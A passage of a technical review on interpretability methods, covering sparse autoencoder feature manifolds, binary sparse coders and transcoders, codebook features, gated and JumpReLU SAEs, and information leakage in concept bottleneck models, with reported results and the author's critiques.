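Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied when tiling happens. They trained SAEs to reconstruct points on a circle of fixed radius and found that adding features kept lowering the loss for a while, with each feature firing on a shorter arc. On some higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling even with 10,000 features.

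They worry mainly that an SAE might use its features to tile common manifolds more finely instead of representing rarer concepts. In one simulation where a manifold was the most frequent concept, an SAE with 100 million features discovered only 3 million concepts.

However, the tiling stopped when the researchers let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, which they consider more realistic. The SAEs then stopped improving at about two features per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis. A circle would therefore have four features, whose strengths give a point's coordinates. Binarising them would preserve only which quarter of the circle the point lies in, which for a circle of months means a range of three months. The paper does not establish which of these solutions SAEs find in real models.

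Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied SAEs trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They found that individual features responded to limited parts of a manifold, and that their strength rose and fell smoothly along it. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features that tracked the last digit, firing on every tenth year, and others that tracked the decade. But many of the features overlapped, and reconstructing a manifold took far more features than the manifold had dimensions. The researchers call this "dilution".

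A higher strength on one of these year features doesn't mean a later year, or more of anything. The quantity can only be read from the group, so researchers need to know which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of finding this out, using three features each for colours, days and temperature. The correlation between activation strengths failed to separate the groups. Two measures based only on whether features fired worked best. One was the probability that a feature fires given that another does. The other was a statistical model of the form

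P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

in which sᵢ is 1 if feature i fires and −1 if it doesn't. The terms hᵢ account for how often each feature fires. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, as tiles on different parts of a circle do.

So yes-or-no data worked better here for finding the groups, but the formulas also differed, and nine features are a small sample. Applied to a whole SAE, the same model found a group of features that nobody had been looking for, which encodes how uncertain a scientific measurement is. That is a matter of degree, even though the analysis treated each feature in the group as either on or off.

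### Comparisons with human judgements

The most direct test of whether a feature's strength measures degree would be to have people rate the intensity of many texts and compare their ratings with the feature's strength on those texts. Recent studies of emotion come close, but they mostly compare emotion words with each other.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed some directions that also varied in neutral text and used the resulting vector as a probe, so their results concern probes rather than SAE features.

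The main axes along which the vectors differ resemble two scales from psychology, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how agitated it is). For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a study with human ratings, the correlations with those ratings were 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) also reports correlations with both scales, in a space of emotions built from SAE features.

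This shows that a model places "outraged" and "nostalgic" at different ends of an arousal scale, but not that a higher score on the anger vector means an angrier message. The link with arousal is also less robust than the one with valence. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) repeated the analysis on two open models, Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B. In both models, correlations with arousal were more than twice as high with stories written by Gemma as with stories written by Apertus. The researchers suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity.

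Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (*ExpertLens*, 2026) compare models with people in another way, and report a closer match to human judgements than with SAE features. They look for neurons that are good at detecting a concept such as "cat", using 400 sentences that contain it and 1,000 that don't. They score each neuron by its average precision, which summarises how well its activation separates the two sets across all thresholds. Neurons that score above 0.5 count as experts on the concept.

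The similarity of two concepts is the number of neurons that are experts on both, divided by the number that are experts on at least one. Fedzechkina and colleagues compared this measure with human similarity ratings for pairs of words. In three models of increasing size, the rank correlations were 0.70, 0.77 and 0.79, while agreement between people was 0.84. Using the exact precision scores instead of the sets of experts gave similar results.

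The numbers ExpertLens discards measure how well a neuron detects cats in general, not how strongly it fires on a particular sentence. The activations stay real-valued until the method has computed the precision scores. ExpertLens therefore shows that a set of neurons can describe a concept well, but it doesn't show whether yes-or-no activations would be enough, or whether a stronger activation means more of the concept.

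Another experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They wrote prompts in which only a number changes, such as how many milligrams of Tylenol a user says they have taken for back pain. The emotion probes' scores changed with the dose. In a similar prompt, the "terrified" probe scored higher for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg. The difference became large only in the model's later layers, so it wasn't just a reaction to the digit.

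Because the wording is nearly constant, the probe can't be responding to a more emotional style. But no people rated the prompts, so the researchers had to assume how the intensity should change. A dose of 8,000 mg is also more certain to be dangerous than a borderline one, so the probe might be measuring confidence rather than intensity.

The researchers also found that the scores track how strongly Claude prefers an activity. They had Claude choose between pairs of 64 activities, then used the choices to rate each activity, much as chess players are rated from their games. Across activities, the ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with the "blissful" probe's scores and −0.74 with the "hostile" probe's. If the scores and ratings were jointly normal, reducing the "blissful" scores to yes or no by splitting them at the median would lower the first correlation to 0.57. The two measured correlations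 are among the strongest from many probes, so chance may have inflated them.

Adding the "blissful" vector to the model's activations raised the ratings by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303, so the link is at least partly causal. But the researchers used the same steering strength each time, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding more of the "blissful" vector would have had a larger effect.

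## What happens when a network's features are forced to be binary?

Quirke and colleagues trained a network whose features output only 0 or 1, because an ordinary SAE might use a feature's exact strength to store information that the feature's short label wouldn't describe. The restriction applies during training, so the whole dictionary can adapt to it, which isn't possible when binarising the output of a finished SAE.

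### How a binary sparse coder works

The encoder first gives every feature a score, as in an ordinary SAE. A step called TopK keeps the k highest scores on each token and sets the others to zero. A binarisation step then replaces each remaining positive score by 1. Suppose that k is 2 and that five features score 4.1, 0.7, 3.2, −0.5 and 1.9. TopK leaves 4.1, 0, 3.2, 0 and 0, which become 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0. The decoder outputs

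x̂ = a + d₁ + d₃

where an ordinary TopK SAE would output a + 4.1d₁ + 3.2d₃.

Each direction now has the same length on every token where the feature fires. The best length is the mean of the ideal strengths on those tokens. If their standard deviation is half the mean, the remaining squared error is a fifth of the feature's average squared contribution, the same share that binarising lost in the earlier calculation. The network can reduce this error by using several features for the same direction. For example, two features with lengths of 1 and 2 can produce strengths of 0, 1, 2 or 3.

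Converting scores to bits also causes a problem in training. Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, which measures how the error responds to a tiny change in that weight. But a tiny change in a score almost never turns a 0 into a 1, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and the encoder would learn nothing. A straight-through estimator avoids this by using the actual step function to compute the output and the slope of a smooth curve to compute the gradient.

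Quirke and colleagues use the logistic function (sigmoid) from earlier. Its slope is 0.25 at a score of 0 but 0.018 at a score of 4, so features with high scores get very little correction during training. They found training was more stable with a temperature of 2. If the temperature divides the score, as it usually does, the slope at 4 rises to 0.052.

This gradient is the slope of a curve that the network doesn't compute, and training can go wrong. When trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, the binary SAEs ended up using almost none of their features. Quirke and colleagues therefore trained them with a different optimiser, so their comparison of binary and ordinary SAEs changes the optimiser as well as the form of the output.

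### Better labels, worse reconstructions

Their main results are for skip-transcoders. A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE but predicts a model component's output from its input, and a skip-transcoder adds a linear map from the input to the output. This map stays real-valued in the binary version, so the binary features don't have to carry all the information.

The interpretability test used the language model Llama 3.1, which wrote an explanation of each feature from 40 texts on which the feature fires. Llama then used the explanation to classify 50 texts on which the feature fires and 50 random texts on which it doesn't. The detection score measures how well Llama can tell whether the feature fires anywhere in a text, and the fuzzing score measures how well it can tell whether the feature fires on a highlighted token. Both are F1 scores, averaged over 100 features from each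 of four layers.

On SmolLM2-135M, the binary skip-transcoders matched or beat the continuous ones on fuzzing in every layer and at every value of k. But they had higher reconstruction error and raised the language model's loss more when they replaced the original component. Some of their features also fired very often. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature fired on more than half of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning, while no continuous feature fired on more than 10%.

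When Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by its firing rate, the binary transcoders lost their advantage and often scored lower. A few frequent features can cause this. With 32 active features per token, ten features that each fire on half of all tokens produce 16% of the firings. If those ten score 0.50 and all the others 0.85, the weighted average is 0.80, while the unweighted average over thousands of features stays close to 0.85.

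The result was different on a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B.

| F1 score on SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by firing rate | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted by firing rate | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Here the binary version did better on all four scores. It's unclear whether the size of the model explains the difference, because these transcoders also used a different optimiser from the smaller ones, and there was only one training run of each kind. Chance may also have affected which features were sampled. If 100 of 100,000 features fire very often, a random sample of 400 contains none of them about two times in three.

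High scores also don't guarantee that a feature fires whenever its label applies. One binary feature for words such as "search" and "looking" had perfect scores but didn't fire on several instances of those words. The test compares activating texts with random ones, which rarely contain "search", so it can't detect such misses.

### Sparse probing

Quirke and colleagues also used sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect concepts from a small number of features. They ran the test before and after fine-tuning the transcoders to preserve the language model's predictions. The table gives the mean and standard error over three training runs on SmolLM2-135M.

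| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 ± 1.7 | 64.5 ± 1.7 | 69.1 ± 2.1 | 64.0 ± 0.5 |
| 9 | 60.3 ± 0.4 | 66.9 ± 3.5 | 60.4 ± 0.7 | 67.8 ± 1.5 |
| 18 | 64.7 ± 2.1 | 68.2 ± 1.0 | 66.4 ± 0.5 | 68.9 ± 0.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 ± 0.6 | 76.4 ± 0.8 | 74.5 ± 0.5 | 77.3 ± 0.4 |

In Quirke and colleagues' table, the binary transcoders scored lower only in layer 0, both before and after fine-tuning. This doesn't match their text, which says the binary transcoders did worse before fine-tuning and better after it. Fine-tuning mainly made the gaps in the later layers clearer, because none of them had been much larger than its margin of error before.

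Classification may be an easy case for binary features, because the answer is a category. In *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations*, Asghari, Ram and Sinha (2026) trained small networks on 73 classification tasks, with a TopK layer that keeps at most 10% of its units active. Making the active units binary lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point at every width they tried. The two versions used the same data and widths, so the comparison isolates the effect of binary values better than most. It doesn't show whether the units are interpretable.

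### Did the polysemanticity move?

Quirke and colleagues suggest that binary transcoders move the information from weak activations into frequent, uninterpretable features, so removing one source of polysemanticity would only create another. They suspect that some polysemanticity can't be removed, but say they can't prove it.

One of their experiments tests part of this idea. They sorted a binary transcoder's features by fuzzing score, divided them into groups with about the same number of firings, and removed one group at a time. Removing a group had the same effect on the language model's loss for all but two very interpretable groups. The uninterpretable features therefore carry information that the model uses. But the experiment doesn't show that a continuous transcoder would have stored the same information in weak activations. A better test would check whether removing those weak activations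 harms the same predictions.

Binarising also can't be the only cause of frequent features, because SAEs with graded strengths have them too. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, which they call dense. They removed the directions of these features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of rarer features didn't have this effect, so the dense features seem to reflect something in the model itself.

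Many of these dense features have a recognisable role, such as tracking a token's position in a sentence or regulating how uncertain the model's next prediction is. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* similarly reports that the two densest features it found for GPT-2 track position in the text and fire on about 40% and 35% of tokens.

Other dense features are hard to label because their meaning depends on the text. Sun and colleagues found pairs of features with opposite directions that seem to track the current topic. In one text, a pair distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from press conferences. When they steered the model with such pairs, a judge could usually match the result to examples from the same text and found 2% to 5% of cases unclear. With examples from other texts, the unclear share rose to 53% to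 80%. Such a feature would score as uninterpretable under a method that requires one label for all texts.

A binary coder may also need frequent features to represent a quantity that varies on every token. Three bits worth 4, 2 and 1 can record any position from 0 to 7, and each bit is on for half of the positions. The last bit is on at every odd position, so the texts that activate it would seem to have nothing in common, even though it helps encode the exact position. Quirke and colleagues did not test whether their frequent features combine in this way.

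TopK might also contribute. A continuous coder can give an unneeded feature a strength close to zero, but in a binary coder each of the k features normally counts in full. So a feature with a very short direction could fill an unneeded place on most tokens. Removing such a feature should do little harm, but the removal experiment found no group of uninterpretable features that could be removed with little harm.

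### Codebooks inside the model

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) put discrete features inside the language model itself. They replaced a component's output with the sum of the k vectors, or codes, closest to it in direction. Each code is either in the sum or not. They then fine-tuned the whole model, using a straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the choice of codes.

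In a model with 410 million parameters, each attention head had 10,000 codes and could use eight at a time. Next-token accuracy on Wikipedia text fell from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the same as for a fine-tuned model with 160 million parameters. With 64 codes at a time, accuracy was 48.4%. Fine-tuning the model was essential, since accuracy was only 31% when the codes alone were trained. Codebook features therefore describe a model that has adapted to them, unlike a transcoder, which describes the original model.

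A head that chooses eight of 10,000 codes can transmit 91 bits per token. The 16 heads in a layer can together transmit 1,456 bits per token, compared with 16,384 for a vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each.

Tamkin and colleagues tested interpretability on sequences of numbers from an artificial system with 100 states. Codes identified the states with an average precision of 97.1%, while the best single neurons reached 70.5% at the same recall. But the network in this test used only one code at a time, and only 64% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 97% for the original network.

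Switching on a code also changes what the model writes. The share of generated texts that mention football rose from 7.5% to 47.5% when the researchers replaced one code per head with a football code, and to 95% when they replaced all eight with copies of it. An advantage of codes is that users don't have to choose a steering strength, although the number of copies acts as one, because eight copies add up to a vector eight times as long.

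### Penalties on how often a bit fires

The binary autoencoder of Cho and colleagues has no TopK step. Every feature with a score of at least zero outputs 1, so the number of active features can vary. To keep the code simple, training penalises the entropy of the bits over a batch of examples, as well as correlations between them. For a bit that is on in a share p of the examples, the penalty is proportional to

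−p log₂ p

which is 0.50 when p is 50% and 0.07 when p is 1%.

Cho and colleagues report that their method avoids dense features. The penalty alone doesn't guarantee this, because it is only 0.01 for a bit that is on 99% of the time. The result may also depend on how they count active features. They treat a feature as significantly active when its bit differs most from its average, so a bit that is usually on counts as active when it's off. A bit that is on half of the time always differs from its average by 0.5, so rarer bits outrank it when they're on.

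The table compares their results with those of a TopK SAE on Llama 3.2-1B. The score is the share of activating tokens that a language model labels as fitting the feature's explanation.

| Layer | Active features, binary | Active features, TopK | Score, binary | Score, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,012 | 3,531 | 0.422 | 0.439 |
| 9 | 4,675 | 3,179 | 0.370 | 0.450 |
| 11 | 5,464 | 3,417 | 0.360 | 0.440 |
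| 14 | 6,120 | 2,702 | 0.324 | 0.389 |

The binary autoencoder had more active features in three of the four layers but a lower average score in all of them. Cho and colleagues think it finds complex features that are hard to put into words. They also suggest that it splits continuous attributes into several bits, which would increase the number of features. The score is lenient on vague explanations because it includes no texts on which the feature is inactive. Some of the baselines also seem to have trained badly; a gated SAE had only 17 active features in layer 5.

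*ISBC* (Iacus and Qi, 2026) controls firing rates more directly. It compresses the embedding of a whole document, a vector that summarises its content, into 16 bits. One penalty pushes the number of active bits towards six, and another pushes every bit towards the same firing rate, so no bit can be always on or always off. Across 127,600 news items, every bit's firing rate was between 33.7% and 39.6%.

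All 16 bits are dense by the standard of Sun and colleagues, but because six of the 16 are active at a time, the average bit has to be active about 37.5% of the time. Such bits are more informative in combination than alone. The news items produced 12,174 different combinations, though Iacus and Qi caution that these combinations depend partly on how training starts.

### Separating presence from strength

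Gated and JumpReLU SAEs take an intermediate approach, in which a threshold decides whether a feature is present and a separate number gives its strength. They address a side effect of the usual SAE penalty on the sum of the strengths. Consider a single feature with a direction of length 1 and an ideal strength of z. Training chooses the strength f that minimises

(z − f)² + λf

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The minimum is at f = z − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative, so every strength comes out too low. This is called shrinkage. If the penalty is instead a fixed charge of λ for each active feature, the best choice is f = z when z is above √λ, and zero otherwise. The table compares both with a binary feature of length 5, using λ = 4.

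| Ideal strength | Penalty on strength | Charge per active feature | Binary feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* reduces shrinkage by splitting the encoder into two parts. For each feature, a gate outputs 0 or 1, the other part estimates the feature's strength, and the two are multiplied. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate's scores. Because the gate's step function would block the gradient, an extra training task requires the positive gate scores to reconstruct the activations on their own. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as ordinary SAEs to reconstruct activations similarly well, and people rated the two kinds of features about equally interpretable.

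Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train a JumpReLU SAE with a fixed charge per active feature. The loss on any given set of tokens doesn't respond to a tiny change in the threshold, unless a score lies exactly at it. But the expected loss over all possible tokens does respond, and its gradient is

(C − λ) · p(θ)

where θ is the threshold, p(θ) is the density of scores at the threshold, and C is the average increase in reconstruction error from dropping the feature there. Training raises the threshold when C is smaller than λ and lowers it when C is larger. In the one-feature example, C is θ², so the threshold settles at √λ.

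Their straight-through estimator approximates this gradient from the tokens whose scores fall within a narrow window around the threshold. It therefore estimates the gradient of the real expected loss. Quirke and colleagues do not justify their sigmoid this way.

A gated SAE whose gate and strength share weights can compute exactly the same functions as a JumpReLU SAE, and the two differ only in how they are trained. On Gemma 2 9B, the JumpReLU SAEs had more dense features (those that fired on over 10% of tokens) than the gated SAEs. The number of dense features thus depends on the training loss, even when the form of the output is the same. In all cases, dense features made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or at most about 80 of 131,000, and in the JumpReLU SAEs they tended to be less interpretable than the others.

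### Mixing binary and continuous features

Quirke and colleagues conclude that they "cannot recommend binary sparse coders for most purposes". They propose a mixture of binary and real-valued features instead, since some concepts are present or absent and others come in degrees. They suggest letting the data determine the proportion. One possible rule, based on the coding formula from earlier, is that a feature should be binary if its strength varies by no more than the error that users tolerate.

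Each of the 2026 designs discussed here uses one form for all its features. Iacus and Qi make every feature binary, while *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps a gate and a strength for each feature and extends this approach to features that are opposites of each other.

Users of a gated SAE can read the gate alone when they only need to know whether a feature is present. For some tasks, this is nearly as useful as knowing the feature's strength. *Less is Enough* (2026) measures how well a set of generated training texts covers the relevant SAE features. Weighting the features by their strength gave only slightly better results than recording which ones fired.

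## Can real-valued concept scores carry hidden information?

Quirke and colleagues suspected that feature strengths carry hidden information. This is hard to test in an SAE because its features come without labels. Hidden information is easier to find in a concept bottleneck model, where people choose and label the concepts before training.

### How a concept bottleneck model works

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then predicts its answer from those concepts alone. The usual test case is CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as black wings. A concept predictor gives each attribute a score between 0 and 1, and an answer predictor uses the scores to name the species.

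Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train the two parts:

- In independent training, the concept predictor learns from the images, and the answer predictor learns from the true concept labels.
- In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first, and the answer predictor then learns from its scores.
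- In joint training, both learn at once by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. A small λ gives the concept labels little weight.

A soft model passes the concept scores themselves to the answer predictor, while a hard model first converts each score to 0 or 1, usually with a threshold of 0.5. Researchers often train hard models independently and soft models jointly, so in many comparisons the models differ in how they were trained as well as in the form of their concepts.

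People can correct these models while using them. If the model misses a bird's black wings, a person can set that concept's score to 1, and the answer predictor then makes a new species prediction. This works as intended only if the score affects the answer solely by indicating whether the wings are black.

### What leakage means

Leakage is information about the answer that travels through a concept's score but isn't part of the concept. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure it as

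I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the answer, c is the hard concept, ĉ is the soft score, and H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The formula gives the amount by which the score reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows whether the concept is present.

Suppose two concepts are independent and each is present half of the time, so the four cases in the table are equally likely. The answer is yes if at least one concept is present. The model exposes only concept 1.

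| Concept 1 | Concept 2 (not exposed) | Answer | Score for concept 1 | Reading at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | no | 0.1 | absent |
| absent | present | yes | 0.3 | absent |
| present | absent | yes | 0.9 | present |
| present | present | yes | 0.9 | present |

If concept 1 is present, the answer is yes and the score adds no information. If it is absent, the answer depends on concept 2, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing whether the score is 0.1 or 0.3 removes all of it. Concept 1 is absent half the time, so the score leaks 0.5 bit on average.

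The usual checks on the concept wouldn't reveal this, because the readings are all correct and the AUC for concept 1 is 1. An answer predictor that outputs yes for any score above 0.2 is always right. But if a person confirms that concept 1 is absent by setting its score to 0, the predictor outputs no, which is wrong in half of those cases. Entering the true value for concept 1 every time would lower the accuracy from 100% to 75%.

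### Scores that predict too much

Joint training encourages leakage because leaked information reduces the error in the answer. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage also occurs without joint training. They trained a model sequentially to judge whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always absent and the model should have been right half of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

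Real-valued concept scores can carry hidden information because they depend on how far an image lies from the concept predictor's boundary, so they preserve some of the arrangement of the images. The score for "is a 4" correlated at −0.72 with the direction along which the images vary most, and that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) repeated the digit test and added simpler ones with clusters of points in a plane. They predicted the answer for a point from the three training examples with the most similar concept values. This tests whether the values contain the information, without depending on how well another network learns to use it. Guessing would be right about half the time.

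| Test data | Soft scores | Hard concepts | Average of hard samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clusters, answer unrelated to the concept | 85.6% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Clusters in which the concept is always absent | 98.1% | 47.4% | 48.7% |
| Digits, without the two that the concepts name | 67.3% | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| Concept slightly ambiguous for one of the answers | 99.5% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
| Concept impossible to determine for one of the answers | 99.7% | 51.9% | 95.2% |

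In the first three tests, the concepts contain no information about the answer. The hard versions stay near 50%, as expected, but the soft scores do much better. In the four-cluster test, for example, points on the same side of the boundary lie at different distances from it depending on their answer, and the soft score reflects that distance.

The last two tests show why people might still want soft scores. In these tests, the difficulty of recognising the concept is a clue to the answer, and a yes-or-no score can't express doubt. The leakage formula also counts this clue as leakage, because it is information beyond whether the concept is present. A doctor who reads a score of 0.5 as "I can't tell from this scan" may not consider it leakage.

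Lockhart and colleagues therefore propose averaging hard samples. They run the concept predictor many times, each time with some randomly chosen neurons switched off, apply the threshold to each result, and average the 0s and 1s. When the scores are far from the threshold, all runs agree and the average no longer shows how far away they were, while disagreement between runs near the threshold gives an average between 0 and 1 that reflects uncertainty. Averaging the scores without applying the threshold doesn't remove the hidden information, since accuracy in the four-cluster test was still 83.7%.

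The method needs many runs for each input, and it recovered little in the test with slight ambiguity. The average is also a real number, so it could still leak hidden information wherever the runs disagree.

### Leakage and correction in trained models

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage in two ways. For concept i, the concepts-task leakage is

CTL = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y))/H(y))

where I(ĉᵢ; y) is the number of bits that the score reveals about the answer and I(cᵢ; y) is the number that the true concept reveals. In the example with two concepts, the answer has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The true concept reveals 0.31 of them and the score reveals all of them, so the CTL is 0.62. The second measure, interconcept leakage or ICL, is similar but compares how much two concepts reveal about each other.

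The CTL can be lower than the leakage formula suggests. A poor score may lose information about its own concept while gaining information about the answer, and the CTL measures only the net gain. The CTL also measures each concept separately, so it misses information that only a combination of scores reveals.

To find out whether leakage matters when people correct a model, Parisini and colleagues set every concept to its true value and compared the model's accuracy with that of an answer predictor trained on true concepts from the start. In one case, they trained two soft models on images of coloured 3D shapes, one with λ at 0.1 and the other at 0.01. Both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and on the answer. After correction, the model with λ at 0.1 matched the comparison predictor, but the one with λ at 0.01 fell 67 percentage points short. Neither model had any concept errors to correct,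 so the loss came entirely from replacing scores with 0s and 1s.

Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss ranged from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84 for the 3D shapes, and was always statistically significant. For ICL, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was significant in five datasets. The models had widely different values of λ, so some nearly ignored the concept labels while others followed them closely. The correlation might be weaker among the models that someone would seriously consider using.

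Leakage fell as λ rose, but it never reached zero in the soft models. It was higher when the models used logits, the unbounded scores that the logistic function turns into probabilities. Removing some concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using an answer predictor too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9.

But a low leakage score isn't always a good sign. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for an energy-based one. The energy-based model scores so low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

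Hidden information can also change a model's answer while its thresholded concept readings stay the same. Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, showed this by making tiny changes to images. They succeeded on 57% of bird images and on 27% to 36% of images of simple shapes. Such a change in the answer would be impossible if it depended only on the thresholded readings. The bird model had learned its concepts badly, though, which may have made its answers easier to change.

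### A comparison from November 2026

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) compares several designs, including a hard model, a latent-class model and a label-free model. Like the hard model, the latent-class model gives its answer predictor 0s and 1s, but it also assigns each image to hidden classes with typical combinations of concepts, so correcting one concept can change the others.

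For example, suppose an image is equally likely to belong to a class of all-black birds or to a class of other birds. A black crown and a black throat each have a probability of 0.9 in the first class and 0.1 in the second, so the probability of a black throat is 0.5. If a person confirms that the crown is black, the weight of the first class rises to 0.9, and the probability of a black throat rises to

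0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

An ordinary hard model would leave it at 0.5. On the bird photographs, five corrections raised the latent-class model's accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for the ordinary hard model. Corrections help unusually much on this dataset because researchers give every bird of a species the same concept labels, so the full set of labels identifies the species.

The label-free model doesn't need people to label images. A language model proposes the concepts, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, estimates how well each concept fits each image. The answer predictor receives real-valued activations.

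Park tested for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images to make them meaningless, then retraining the models. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the accuracy of the hard and latent-class models fell to 1%, which is chance level. The label-free model reached 65.3%, about the same as with the real labels.

Corrections gave a similar picture on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories and 143 concepts.

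| Model | Accuracy before correction | After 50 corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Latent-class | 87.7% | 89.9% |
| Hard | 86.8% | 89.3% |
| Label-free | 86.7% | 77.8% |

The label-free model differs from the others in how its concepts are learned and corrected, as well as in their form. Correcting a concept means replacing its activation with the average for training images that have the same label. The result on shuffled labels is probably also due to the number of concepts. There are 892 for CIFAR-100, and that many real-valued measurements of an image can preserve most of its content even if each one is meaningless.

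People also make mistakes when they correct a model. Park simulated this on the bird photographs by making 20% of the corrections wrong. The latent-class model's accuracy, averaged over the whole series of corrections, was 82.3% when it treated every correction as certain and 93.7% when it allowed for the error rate. In the hard model, allowing for errors by entering 0.8 instead of 1 and 0.2 instead of 0 lowered the average from 83.0% to 75.5%. Its answer predictor had been trained on 0s and 1s and had not learned to handle values in between.

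### When concepts are missing

The bird photographs have enough concepts to identify every species, but most real tasks probably don't. Ragkousis and Parbhoo kept only 45 of the 112 bird concepts and compared several kinds of training, using an answer predictor whose decisions can be written as logical rules.

| Model | Answer predictor learned from | Input in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | true concepts | 0 or 1 | 56.1% |
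| Independent, soft | true concepts | scores | 53.7% |
| Sequential, soft | scores | scores | 65.2% |
| Joint, soft (λ = 1) | scores | scores | 69.4% |

The first three models have the same concept accuracy, 94.8%, so better concept recognition doesn't explain the differences between them. The first two differ only in the form of the input, and the one given soft scores did slightly worse. Soft scores helped only when the answer predictor was trained on them, which is also when it can learn to use leaked information.

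Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary when the concepts don't determine the answer, because a model that uses only the concepts can't be accurate. He calls leakage benign if the model's representation keeps the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and if each concept's own information stays in a separate part, so that a person can correct the concept without destroying the rest.

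To encourage this, he adds a penalty for wrong answers when all concepts have their true values. He tests the penalty on a hybrid model, which has a second path around the concepts. With 22 bird concepts and 500 additional unnamed activations, the hybrid reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the unnamed activations. The hybrid also responded well to corrections.

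Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and the independent model had 4.3 of the five in common, about as many as two independent models trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without the penalty, the hybrid had only 2.0 in common with the independent model. This suggests that the penalty keeps the named concepts important, but most of the additional 26 percentage points still come from the unnamed activations, which a user can't inspect by name.

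Parisini and colleagues illustrate why this might matter with a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If information about spread leaks into the score for tumour grade, a doctor can't see it or safely correct the grade. They also point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still leak heavily, as happens in concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a vector instead of a single score.

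Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage would explain no more of the answer and would be less accurate. That is a good reason to prefer the hybrid when accuracy matters most. It is a weaker reason when the doctor needs to know what a recommendation depends on, because a hard model's lower accuracy at least shows that the concepts are insufficient.

### What the remedies cost

The tree-based method of Ragkousis and Parbhoo allows leakage only where the hard concepts don't fully separate the species. They first train a decision tree on the hard concepts to sort the images by a series of yes-or-no questions. If a group at the end of a branch still contains several species, a further split may use the soft scores of the concepts on that branch. They estimate the leakage from the drop in entropy that this split produces.

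In one case, the hard concepts couldn't separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers, so the added split used the probability that the bird has a solid breast pattern, with a cut-off of 70%. A user can see where the model relies on a score and choose to ignore that split.

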